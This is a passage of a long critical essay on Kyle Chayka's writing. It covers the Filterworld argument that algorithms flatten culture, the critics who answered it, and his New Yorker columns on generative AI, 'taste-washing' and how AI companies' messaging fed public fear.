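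Chayka finds a clearer example of creators adapting to algorithms in music. He told Fresh Air that if a song has to work as a ten-second TikTok sound, it needs its catchiest hook at the start. He sees something similar in television scenes that seem written to become GIFs.

The dates are a problem for Chayka's central example, the coffee shop. He puts the main switch to ranked social feeds at around 2015 and 2016. But Schwulst had been collecting her interiors since 2011, and by August 2016 Chayka could already describe the white loft with the subway-tile bathroom as being "in every city". Ranked Instagram posts can hardly have caused a style that was everywhere within a year or so of their arrival. Search results on Airbnb, Yelp and Foursquare are likelier causes, as is the spread of photographs of nice cafés. Chayka gave roughly this explanation in 2016, when he compared the internet's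 influence to that of television in the last century. That earlier, looser explanation fits the cafés better than the one in the book's subtitle, *How Algorithms Flattened Culture*.

The style also has causes older than the platforms. The blogger Haldar argued that AirSpace long predates Airbnb and is simply how Western multinationals like to be seen. Chayka told Hagel, in *Filterworld Architecture*, that the architect Rem Koolhaas was already comparing international architecture to McDonald's in 1995. *The Longing for Less* gives a different history of these interiors, in which fashion brands adopted the look of Donald Judd's SoHo loft from the 1980s onwards. The platforms may well still have spread an existing style faster and further.

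A randomised experiment on Spotify gave mixed evidence on whether recommendations narrow what people consume. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), David Holtz and colleagues recommended podcasts to one group of users based on their music listening, and to another based on what was popular with people of their age and sex. Personalised recommendations increased the number of podcasts streamed by about 29 percent. They reduced the variety in the average person's listening by about 12 percent, but variety across all listeners rose by about 6 percent as people's listening became less alike.

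The fall in individual variety is good evidence for Chayka's picture of the passive consumer. The rise in overall variety counts against the idea that everyone ends up with the same thing, although the comparison was with a popularity chart, which is about as uniform as recommendations get. The experiment also measured listeners over a short period and did not look at whether podcasters changed their shows, which would be the real test of flattening. Chayka's evidence that creators change their work consists of interviews and examples.

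Chayka would probably accept the first half of the result and reinterpret the second. He told Fresh Air that feeds "atomise" experience, because no one can tell what others are seeing. But people who are isolated in this way can still be watching different videos made to the same template. He cites an academic who created several Netflix accounts, used one only for romantic comedies, another only for sports documentaries and another only for thrillers, and compared what they were shown. Netflix changed the thumbnails to suit each account, so the sports fan might see a romantic comedy advertised with its one sports scene. The academic term for this is "corrupt personalisation", the appearance of personal choice without the substance. The example shows how a service can make one film look like many, but it offers little evidence on whether the films themselves have become more alike.

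### "Mostly your fault"

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the Verge essay in a Marginal Revolution post, *Whiners, in this case whiners about Airspace*. He called the essay interesting and its point valid, but asked whether people stuck in AirSpace were mostly to blame themselves. He pointed out that Northern Virginia has some of the richest counties in the United States, yet most of it looks nothing like AirSpace, and neither does most of Manhattan or San Francisco. Seoul has some AirSpace, but also dense low-rise neighbourhoods full of small, old-fashioned restaurants. Cowen put AirSpace at 2 to 3 percent of our living space and said anyone who wants to can immerse themselves in it. The figure is a guess, but it is a useful corrective to Chayka, who saw these rooms wherever he went. One of the two commenters at Archinect similarly asked whether the sample was biased.

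Ian Maleney was less polite in *The Gate Keepers* (Dublin Review of Books, 2024). He seized on Chayka's 2019 trip to Iceland. Chayka chose a loft-style Airbnb near an "industrial-chic" coffee shop he had picked out in advance on Google Maps, and was dismayed to find a large photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge on the wall. Maleney writes that Chayka "gets everything he asks for" and is disappointed only to learn that his tastes are generic. Chayka more or less admits this in the book, where he says he felt "comforted and paradoxically at home" in generic coffee shops and did some of his best work there.

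This criticism of Chayka's evidence is hard to answer, because anyone who searches a map for "hipster coffee shop" will find hipster coffee shops. But it doesn't explain why those shops look the same in Tokyo and Berlin, which was Chayka's original question. Cowen's advice helps visitors, who can walk to another street. It is less useful to café owners who choose their decor believing that visitors pick cafés from photographs on a phone.

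Maleney's second objection is more serious. Chayka writes that the rule of culture in Filterworld is "Go viral or die", but offers Frank Ocean's album *Blonde* and Rachel Cusk's nearly plotless novel *Outline* as exceptions. *Blonde* was one of the most eagerly awaited albums of its time and an immediate success. *Outline* sold well and for a while appeared widely on Twitter and Instagram, with a clean, minimalist cover well suited to photographs. Maleney argues that if slow and difficult work can do this well in the feeds, then the feeds are more flexible than Chayka's rules allow, and may even promote novelty.

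One of Chayka's own examples points the same way. City pop, a glossy Japanese style of the 1970s and 1980s, had been largely forgotten even in Japan. Some DJs brought it back in the 2000s, and then YouTube's recommendations gave it a large American audience before any record executive had noticed. He described this to On the Media as a "democratic revival". He told Fresh Air that algorithms are "an ambivalent force", useful for finding people and things one likes but flattening when people rely on them too much. This position is much milder and more defensible than "Go viral or die".

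### Curators and other remedies

Chayka's main remedy is human curation. His book contrasts an Amazon bookshop, stocked according to the company's sales data, with McNally Jackson in SoHo, where the staff choose what to display on the tables. The Amazon shop struck him as "curiously homogenous and ultimately boring". Sydney Review of Books' *Everything is somehow alike* quotes his tribute to the McNally Jackson tables, which "always seemed to say: Just trust us". On the radio he discussed a DJ who plays a thirty-minute Indian raga and explains afterwards why it matters. He says a good curator pairs things so that the listener learns from the combination, and asks for some patience in return. He finds that Spotify, by contrast, soon goes back to a song he is unlikely to turn off.

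Chayka thinks people should directly pay such curators and the artists they like, even though this costs more than a $10 monthly subscription to nearly all the music in the world. Study Hall and Dirt were based on the same principle.

Maleney thinks Chayka's cure is a return to the old gatekeepers. Chayka concedes that these editors, curators and record executives had racial and gender biases and shut people out, but he still wants people with "deep knowledge about or passion for the subject" to arrange culture. Maleney asks who appoints them, and would rather a critic gave him an opinion to argue with than told him what to like. His worry is fair, since Chayka is a staff writer at The New Yorker and stands to gain if readers go back to trusting magazines. City pop's revival took both the DJs and YouTube, which suggests that people need not choose between human curators and algorithms. When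 his interviewer at On the Media said that this was not a pure either/or, Chayka agreed that algorithms are needed to sort information.

He also wants regulation. He would let users opt out of recommendations, make platforms disclose what their rankings take into account, and bar material such as self-harm content from algorithmic promotion. His example for the last measure is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide after platforms had recommended such material to her. Pinterest had even emailed her suggestions. He would also consider making Meta sell Instagram or WhatsApp so that they had to compete. The European Union already requires some transparency and an opt-out under its Digital Services Act, and he told On the Media that the United States was "way, way, way behind". The case for these rules is strong, but it rests on safety and consumer choice and doesn't depend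 on whether algorithms flatten culture.

In the meantime, people can log off, as Chayka did for a few months from about September 2022 while finishing the book. He missed the thumb motion of scrolling so much that he downloaded apps for flicking imaginary light switches. He took fewer photographs and read David Brooks out of boredom, and his head eventually cleared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are TikTok and Instagram dulling your taste?* (2024). Maleney called his break the cold turkey "of an addict who doesn't really want to quit".

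### Is it only the algorithms?

Reviewers disagreed about how much of the thesis to accept. Reason's *Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms* called it "startlingly flimsy", while the reviewer in The New Republic found it "hard to dispute" but complained that it explained too little. The New Republic reviewer placed Chayka among critics who think culture has stagnated, such as Jason Farago of The New York Times and his colleague Ross Douthat, who wrote *The Decadent Society*. Douthat thinks stagnation has many entangled causes, economic and demographic as well as cultural, so no single remedy will work.

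The reviewer largely sides with Douthat, arguing that the cheap rent artists have always needed to take risks has almost disappeared from big American cities, and that Hollywood, creative-writing programmes and unequal schooling deserve as much blame as TikTok. The reviewer also argues that Chayka overrates the platforms' reach, since Netflix had only 247 million subscribers and Spotify 226 million. The true audiences are larger, because subscribers share accounts and Spotify's figure leaves out everyone who listens free with adverts, but the reviewer is right that most of the world used neither. The review also lists things that do seem new, including Patricia Lockwood's prose, podcasts, memes and the supercut.

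The review's sharpest line is that *Filterworld* "begins as cultural criticism and ends as self-help". This must have stung, because Chayka had made the same criticism of Marie Kondo. In *The Longing for Less* he complained that tidying a bedroom does nothing to improve the world outside it. Subscribing to the Criterion Channel, the film-streaming service he recommends in *Filterworld*, doesn't change the world much either. His proposals for regulation partly answer the self-help charge. The reviewer dismissed them as asking for "a kinder executioner", which seems unfair, since the rules could at least keep self-harm images out of a teenager's inbox.

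### Wanting the numbness

Chayka has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. In *How algorithms flattened culture*, an interview for the magazine Tank that seems to date from 2025, Pini asked him whether people actually desire to submit to the algorithm. He replied that they would not go along with it otherwise. "We want the numbness, we want the meaninglessness," he said, and compared a feed to a sensory deprivation tank. This largely concedes Cowen's point, although Chayka did not conclude that the numbness was harmless. He also said that one of Filterworld's tricks is to convince people there is no alternative, when they could go to a library and pick up a random book.

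He was gloomier about artists and designers who try to resist. The smooth white style of AirSpace has given way to rough surfaces, crafts and odd old objects, a change he also discussed in One Thing's *Airbnb's relaunch and the texture era of design*. He told Pini that he liked a small Instagram account that mixed French and Japanese antiques, but immediately thought that within a year everyone would have copied it and made it a cliché. He may be right, but fashions wore out before feeds existed, and in 2016 he allowed that the reclaimed-wood tables might be a passing fad. If styles now come and go faster, that is a different complaint from culture being stuck.

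In *Filterworld*, Chayka grants that quality is subjective and argues instead that recommendations erode personal taste, as MPR News' *In 'Filterworld,' only you can save yourself from bad taste* (2024) points out. But after his concession about numbness, if people choose the feed partly because they enjoy it, he also needs to show them what they are missing. He began to do this on Fresh Air, where he said his real fear was losing the Fellini film "so challenging you think about it for the rest of your life".

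Chayka appears to make that argument in his third book, *How to Be Moved*. His website describes it as a book about life-changing encounters with culture and sensory experience, which sounds closer to the morning among Judd's concrete boxes than to the Echo Look. In a 2026 newsletter, *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, he wrote that he wanted to move on from taking technology apart to "rebuilding the human experience". Doubleday will publish the book, but his website gives no date.

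## The "Infinite Scroll" column and its writing on AI

Chayka started writing for The New Yorker in 2020, the year *The Longing for Less* came out. His website lists six pieces from that year, including a report on the rush for country houses during the pandemic and an essay on "ambient TV", his term for streaming shows that are interesting but easy to ignore. In July 2021 the magazine made him a contributing writer on internet technology and culture, as Ahmed (2021) reported in *New Yorker adds three as contributing writers*.

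CJR dates the start of "Infinite Scroll" to the same year, and it was calling Chayka a staff writer by March 2023. Wisconsin Public Radio, however, calls him a contributing writer in a biography that mentions *Filterworld*, and the California radio station KCRW gives both titles on one page. The stations probably kept old biographies, and his promotion probably came between July 2021 and March 2023.

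### How a column starts

Chayka told CJR that a column begins with "a dawning feeling". He notices something, starts seeing it everywhere, and tries to lead readers to the same realisation in the same order. "Notes on Vibe", a 2021 essay about TikTok, started when he noticed how many people were saying "vibes" and wondered what they meant. He had found AirSpace in much the same way. Tyler Cowen's objection to that essay also applies to the method, because a writer who has begun to see something everywhere will have trouble judging how common it is.

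Chayka tries to pick subjects that will still be worth reading about in a month, or "God forbid, a year or ten years". His model is Walter Benjamin, the German critic who wrote newspaper columns about Berlin and the new technologies of the 1930s, and he keeps a few anthologies of Benjamin's work nearby. He leaves the detailed reporting to others. He told CJR that Taylor Lorenz and Ryan Broderick know the internet better than he does, that Mike Isaac and Ryan Mac have the sources inside Facebook and Google, and that his own work "piggybacks" on theirs. He wants to explain to people what they already experience when they use an app.

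Chayka usually names a pattern to complain about it, but marketing people put it in the pitch deck for their next start-up. He wishes they were less enthusiastic. "Guys, can't you appreciate it as literature?" he said.

The New Yorker also changed his prose. Not all of its readers are 25-year-olds on TikTok, so he could no longer assume they had seen a meme and had to introduce ideas slowly. Instead of asking himself what essay he wants to write, he now asks how to reach the reader. He called this "a little ego death" and said it had made him a clearer writer. The change also made him a useful guide to generative AI, which many of his readers were just starting to hear about.

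### The average answer

Chayka set out his theory of generative AI in the same interview, four months after the release of ChatGPT. He said feeds had pushed people towards a standard by promoting only certain kinds of post. For example, asking people what they had for breakfast always worked on Twitter, so users kept doing it. AI tools, he said, "generate that average solution immediately", because they default to archetypes and clichés.

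This argument is shorter than the one in *Filterworld*, in which creators had to learn what a platform rewarded. With a chatbot, nobody has to learn that, because the software has already absorbed it from everyone else's work.

In 2023, Chayka based his view of AI-generated work on what he saw people making, such as fan fiction and pictures of *Lord of the Rings* elves dressed as *Star Wars* characters. He found it "mostly very dull and bad so far", but thought artists could do better if they used the tools critically. For The New Yorker, he interviewed Paul Trillo, who had made an experimental short film with several AI tools. In 2024, he went on the magazine's podcast to discuss blunders by OpenAI and Google, including a ChatGPT voice that sounded suspiciously like Scarlett Johansson in the film *Her*.

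Researchers can easily test this theory by giving a chatbot to some writers and not others, whereas they cannot rerun the 2010s without Instagram. *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, his column of June 2025, opens with an experiment of this kind. The MIT Media Lab asked more than fifty students from universities around Boston to write essays like those on the SAT, an American university entrance test. One question was whether our achievements must benefit others to make us happy. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no help. Nataliya Kosmyna, who co-wrote the working paper, said that the ChatGPT users showed less brain activity than the other two groups.

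The ChatGPT users also struggled to quote what they had just written, and they kept repeating the same few phrases. The researchers warned that habitual use could lead to "cognitive debt", a dependence on chatbots that would eventually reduce people's creativity and critical thinking.

With a little over fifty students split into three groups, each group had only about seventeen. The task may also have exaggerated the effect, since an entrance-test essay on happiness invites stock answers from anyone. Brain activity is the wrong measurement for the claim in Chayka's title, because it may show that the students made less effort, but people can make little effort and still disagree with one another. The repeated phrases are closer to the evidence he needs, but they show similarity in essays that ChatGPT helped to write, not in the students' thoughts.

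The column also featured research from Cornell and Santa Clara universities. *Additional reading* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), a page on the MIT experiment's website, discusses the column and then a preprint of a much larger study from a Max Planck Institute in Germany. The researchers examined 740,249 hours of speech from academic YouTube talks and podcasts, and found that after ChatGPT's release, words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common. The preprint describes the start of a "closed cultural feedback loop" between people and machines, which is close to what Chayka feared in 2018 when an Amazon camera graded his clothes.

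People can use the same few fashionable words without thinking alike, and some of the lecturers were presumably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped write. But the study used speech from people's ordinary work rather than from a laboratory. The evidence that chatbots make people's language more alike seems stronger than any evidence Chayka had about the effects of feeds.

### "More or less the same thing every week"

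The column annoyed the editors of n+1, a literary magazine that had published Chayka in 2016. n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025) attacks what it calls the "AI-and-I essay", in which a literary writer considers, in the first person, a technology that may replace literary writers. The editors counted more than a dozen essays on AI and the mind in The New Yorker between April and July 2025. The version that Truthdig republished has one sentence on Chayka, about the irony of his complaining about sameness when he is paid to produce "more or less the same thing every week".

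The joke is partly fair, since Chayka had by then been writing about sameness for nine years. The rest of the criticism fits him less well. The editors describe a writer who begins as a sceptic, tries a chatbot, is impressed, and ends by defending human beings because they make mistakes. Hua Hsu of The New Yorker found ChatGPT intoxicatingly quick at a scheduling task, and later wrote that risk, doubt and failure "make us human". His colleague Joshua Rothman had an "uh-oh" moment over his personal finances. The editors ask whether our worst qualities are really the best we can do. They quote no such conversion from Chayka, whose column relied on other people's experiments. The editors also complain that these essays all use similar data, though they cite the MIT study themselves.

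They object mainly to resignation about AI. They want publishers to refuse AI writing outright and people to feel ashamed of using it. As a precedent, they cite the contract Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023, which bars studios from replacing writers with AI or making them use it. They defend the Luddites, the English weavers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, for understanding that technology is political. In 2025, by contrast, Chayka was mostly describing what chatbots did to prose and was not yet telling anyone to fight them.

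As a first step, the editors told readers to "develop an ear" for the difference between human and machine prose. They expected this to get harder until AI stopped improving, which they thought would happen. AI kept improving, and six months later a newspaper poll found that readers were bad at telling the two apart.

### Taste-washing

In a March 2026 column about the word "taste", Chayka observed that it had become as much of a cliché in Silicon Valley as "disruption" was in the 2010s. Nguyen quotes some examples in *Why We Like Things*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, tweeted that taste would matter more once anyone could make anything, because "the big differentiator is what you choose to make". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill".

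Chayka thinks AI companies use the word "taste" because people outside Silicon Valley find their products unappealing and often see them as a threat to their livelihoods. He calls this "taste-washing" because it puts "a veneer of liberal humanism" on technologies he considers anti-humanist. Like "greenwashing", the term implies that the companies are covering something up.

The accusation fits some cases better than others. Plinth, a British art and design company, applied the term to a denim chore jacket from the surveillance firm Palantir, Anthropic's pop-up coffee shops and Mark Zuckerberg's front-row seat at Milan Fashion Week. These were all aimed at the public, whereas Graham and Brockman seem to have been talking to founders and programmers, who already consider AI respectable.

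Nguyen, who has worked as a designer at a tech start-up, has a better explanation for the talk of taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that it comes from anxiety. If OpenAI's coding agent writes the code, programmers have to explain why they are still needed, and "taste" is a flattering answer that nobody can check. Weatherby doubts that the answer is true, because chatbots have already absorbed human judgements of taste from the criticism they are trained on and from the people who rate their answers.

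The philosophy blog It's Her Factory also starts from Chayka's column, but is harder on the humanism he thinks the companies are borrowing. For Kant, calling something beautiful meant claiming that everyone ought to agree. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* points out that "everyone" left out women, people who weren't white and the working class. The new version of taste drops even the claim to speak for others. When Nitin Nohria, a former dean of Harvard Business School, calls taste "the human fingerprint on decision making", he means a boss's preference, which counts because the boss is in charge. On this account, taste serves to justify executives' authority over their staff as much as to improve a company's image. Chayka's term leaves this out, and it makes liberal humanism seem more innocent than it was.

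In the same column, Chayka discussed a New York Times poll that asked readers to choose between passages from well-known books and passages by AI. Nearly half preferred the AI. Chayka asked whether AI could now write like the novelist Hilary Mantel, but suggested instead that the internet had become so polluted that it "has warped our ability to exercise taste at all".

This is his weakest argument about AI. If readers had preferred Mantel, he could have said that human writing was better, but since many didn't, he says that something is wrong with the readers, so no result could have counted against him. The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Filterworld*, where he grants that quality is subjective. A simpler explanation is that AI had become good at writing short passages, and that "dull and bad" was a fair description of the tools of early 2023 but not of these. The poll does little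 to undermine his older theory, since an average answer could well please about half its readers.

He could have objected that a passage is too short a test, because much of what a novelist does takes longer than a paragraph. Nguyen compares whole stories. She writes that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books, going by the company's settlement with authors whose work it had copied, yet no story by Claude Opus 4.8 has pleased her more than those of Lydia Davis, who has read far fewer. She attributes the difference to selection and to the odd ways people come to like things. For example, she orders cardamom buns because an ex-girlfriend grew up speaking Swedish.

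Chayka advises people to think actively about their own taste and separate it from "the influence of digital machinery". Nguyen, by contrast, thinks people refine their taste by explaining it to one another. She also learned from online image feeds. She spent her adolescence scrolling through posters and fashion scans on Tumblr when she should have been doing homework, and it made her a designer.

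Chayka was still discussing the subject in May 2026, when he talked with the critic Sophie Haigney and the editor Nadja Spiegelman for The New York Times. *Which Has Better Taste* (Spiegelman, Chayka and Haigney, 2026) covers "taste slop" and what would happen to culture if the internet shrank to a few chatbots.

### Who frightened the public

A Chayka column that RealClearBooks listed on 9 April 2026 begins with the Luddites and reviews *Techno-Negative*, Dekeyser's history of people who destroyed technology, from the ancient Greeks to French software developers who burned down tech offices. Chayka enjoyed the story of a twelfth-century historian who accused Pope Sylvester II of having a demon build him an all-knowing talking head. "Sylvester had evil statuary; we have ChatGPT," he wrote, in a passage he sent to his newsletter subscribers in *RIP Millennial lifestyle brands*. He added "Amen!"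 to Dekeyser's summary of the medieval Church's view that sin is the hidden condition of technology.

The next morning a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's office. Two days later police arrested two more people on suspicion of firing a gun at the house. Altman called for calmer language about AI. According to Kong (2026), in *Get In, Everyone—We're Going to Eat the Rich*, Altman also implied on his blog that a critical profile of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz was partly to blame. The profile had appeared in Chayka's own magazine, The New Yorker, and Chayka took up the question of blame within the week.

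In "A.I. Has a Message Problem of Its Own Making", Chayka blames AI companies for the public's fear of AI. In a passage that Malik (2026) quotes in *Eat Your Words*, he writes that their messaging has always relied on "a self-serving paradox", describing the technology as so dangerous that the public can trust only the few opaque businesses building it. His best example is Altman, who once said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also quotes Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who compared Anthropic to an arsonist selling fire extinguishers. Chayka writes that if companies keep telling people that a product will take their jobs and may kill them, people "just might start to believe" them.

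Chayka does not say whether the warnings are true. As Malik paraphrases him, if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, then unelected people are leading everyone towards a catastrophe, and if it isn't, the economy will suffer when the hype wears off. This lets Chayka criticise the companies without judging the technology. But a self-serving warning can still be correct, and some of the people who give these warnings have nothing to sell. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed such people, the "doomers", for the violence. Chayka's argument is a good answer to Lehane, since Altman had said the same things as the doomers, but it doesn't help readers decide how worried to be about AI.

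Chayka cites a Gallup survey of Generation Z as evidence of the fear. In it, 42 percent felt anxious about AI and 31 percent felt angry, but the figures don't show what caused those feelings. Kong, who thinks Chayka put the point "pretty perfectly", adds that 80 percent of the respondents said using AI made learning harder. They could have formed that view at school without hearing anything from Altman.

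Kong doubts that the anger is mainly about AI. She sees a class conflict that is also about rents, grocery prices and low wages. She compares the attacks on Altman with a fire that destroyed a California warehouse a few days earlier. The man accused of starting it had said in a video, "Should have paid us more." If she is right, gentler talk from AI companies would calm very few people.

Malik, an investor and writer who uses AI constantly and believes in it, agrees with Chayka about the messaging and says it won't change because the frightening story attracts money. Without that story, he writes, OpenAI would be a very good software company worth perhaps a few billion dollars instead of $850 billion. Chayka found the same fear among small investors. His later column on the trade in unofficial stakes in Anthropic describes buyers who end up three layers away from the engineer who owns the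 shares. Chayka writes that many people expect AI to create a "permanent underclass", so they try to cash in while they can.

### Scrawls and Lego

Chayka's other AI columns of 2026 are about people who make things. "A Lo-Fi Rebellion Against A.I." describes artists and designers who have turned to scrawled or seemingly botched work because anyone can now get a glossy picture by typing a request. The trend forecaster Emily Segal calls such glossy images "tasteslop". Chayka sympathises with the artists and designers, whose livelihoods are at stake. But n+1's objection does apply to him here, because people can also ask a machine for mistakes, so mistakes don't reliably show that a person made the work.

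He was also the first to report that a team called Explosive News had made a series of AI-generated, Lego-style videos that mocked Donald Trump and set Iran's resistance to American bombing to rap. Chayka wrote that AI tools had caused "a kind of leveling", since anyone anywhere can now work in the same visual styles. This is another case of flattening, but it gave a small pro-Iranian team the means to reach an American audience. He wrote that the team's spokesman, unlike the cynical trolls American viewers might expect, quoted a Persian proverb and the Qur'an and said that every frame felt like one of the team's own children.
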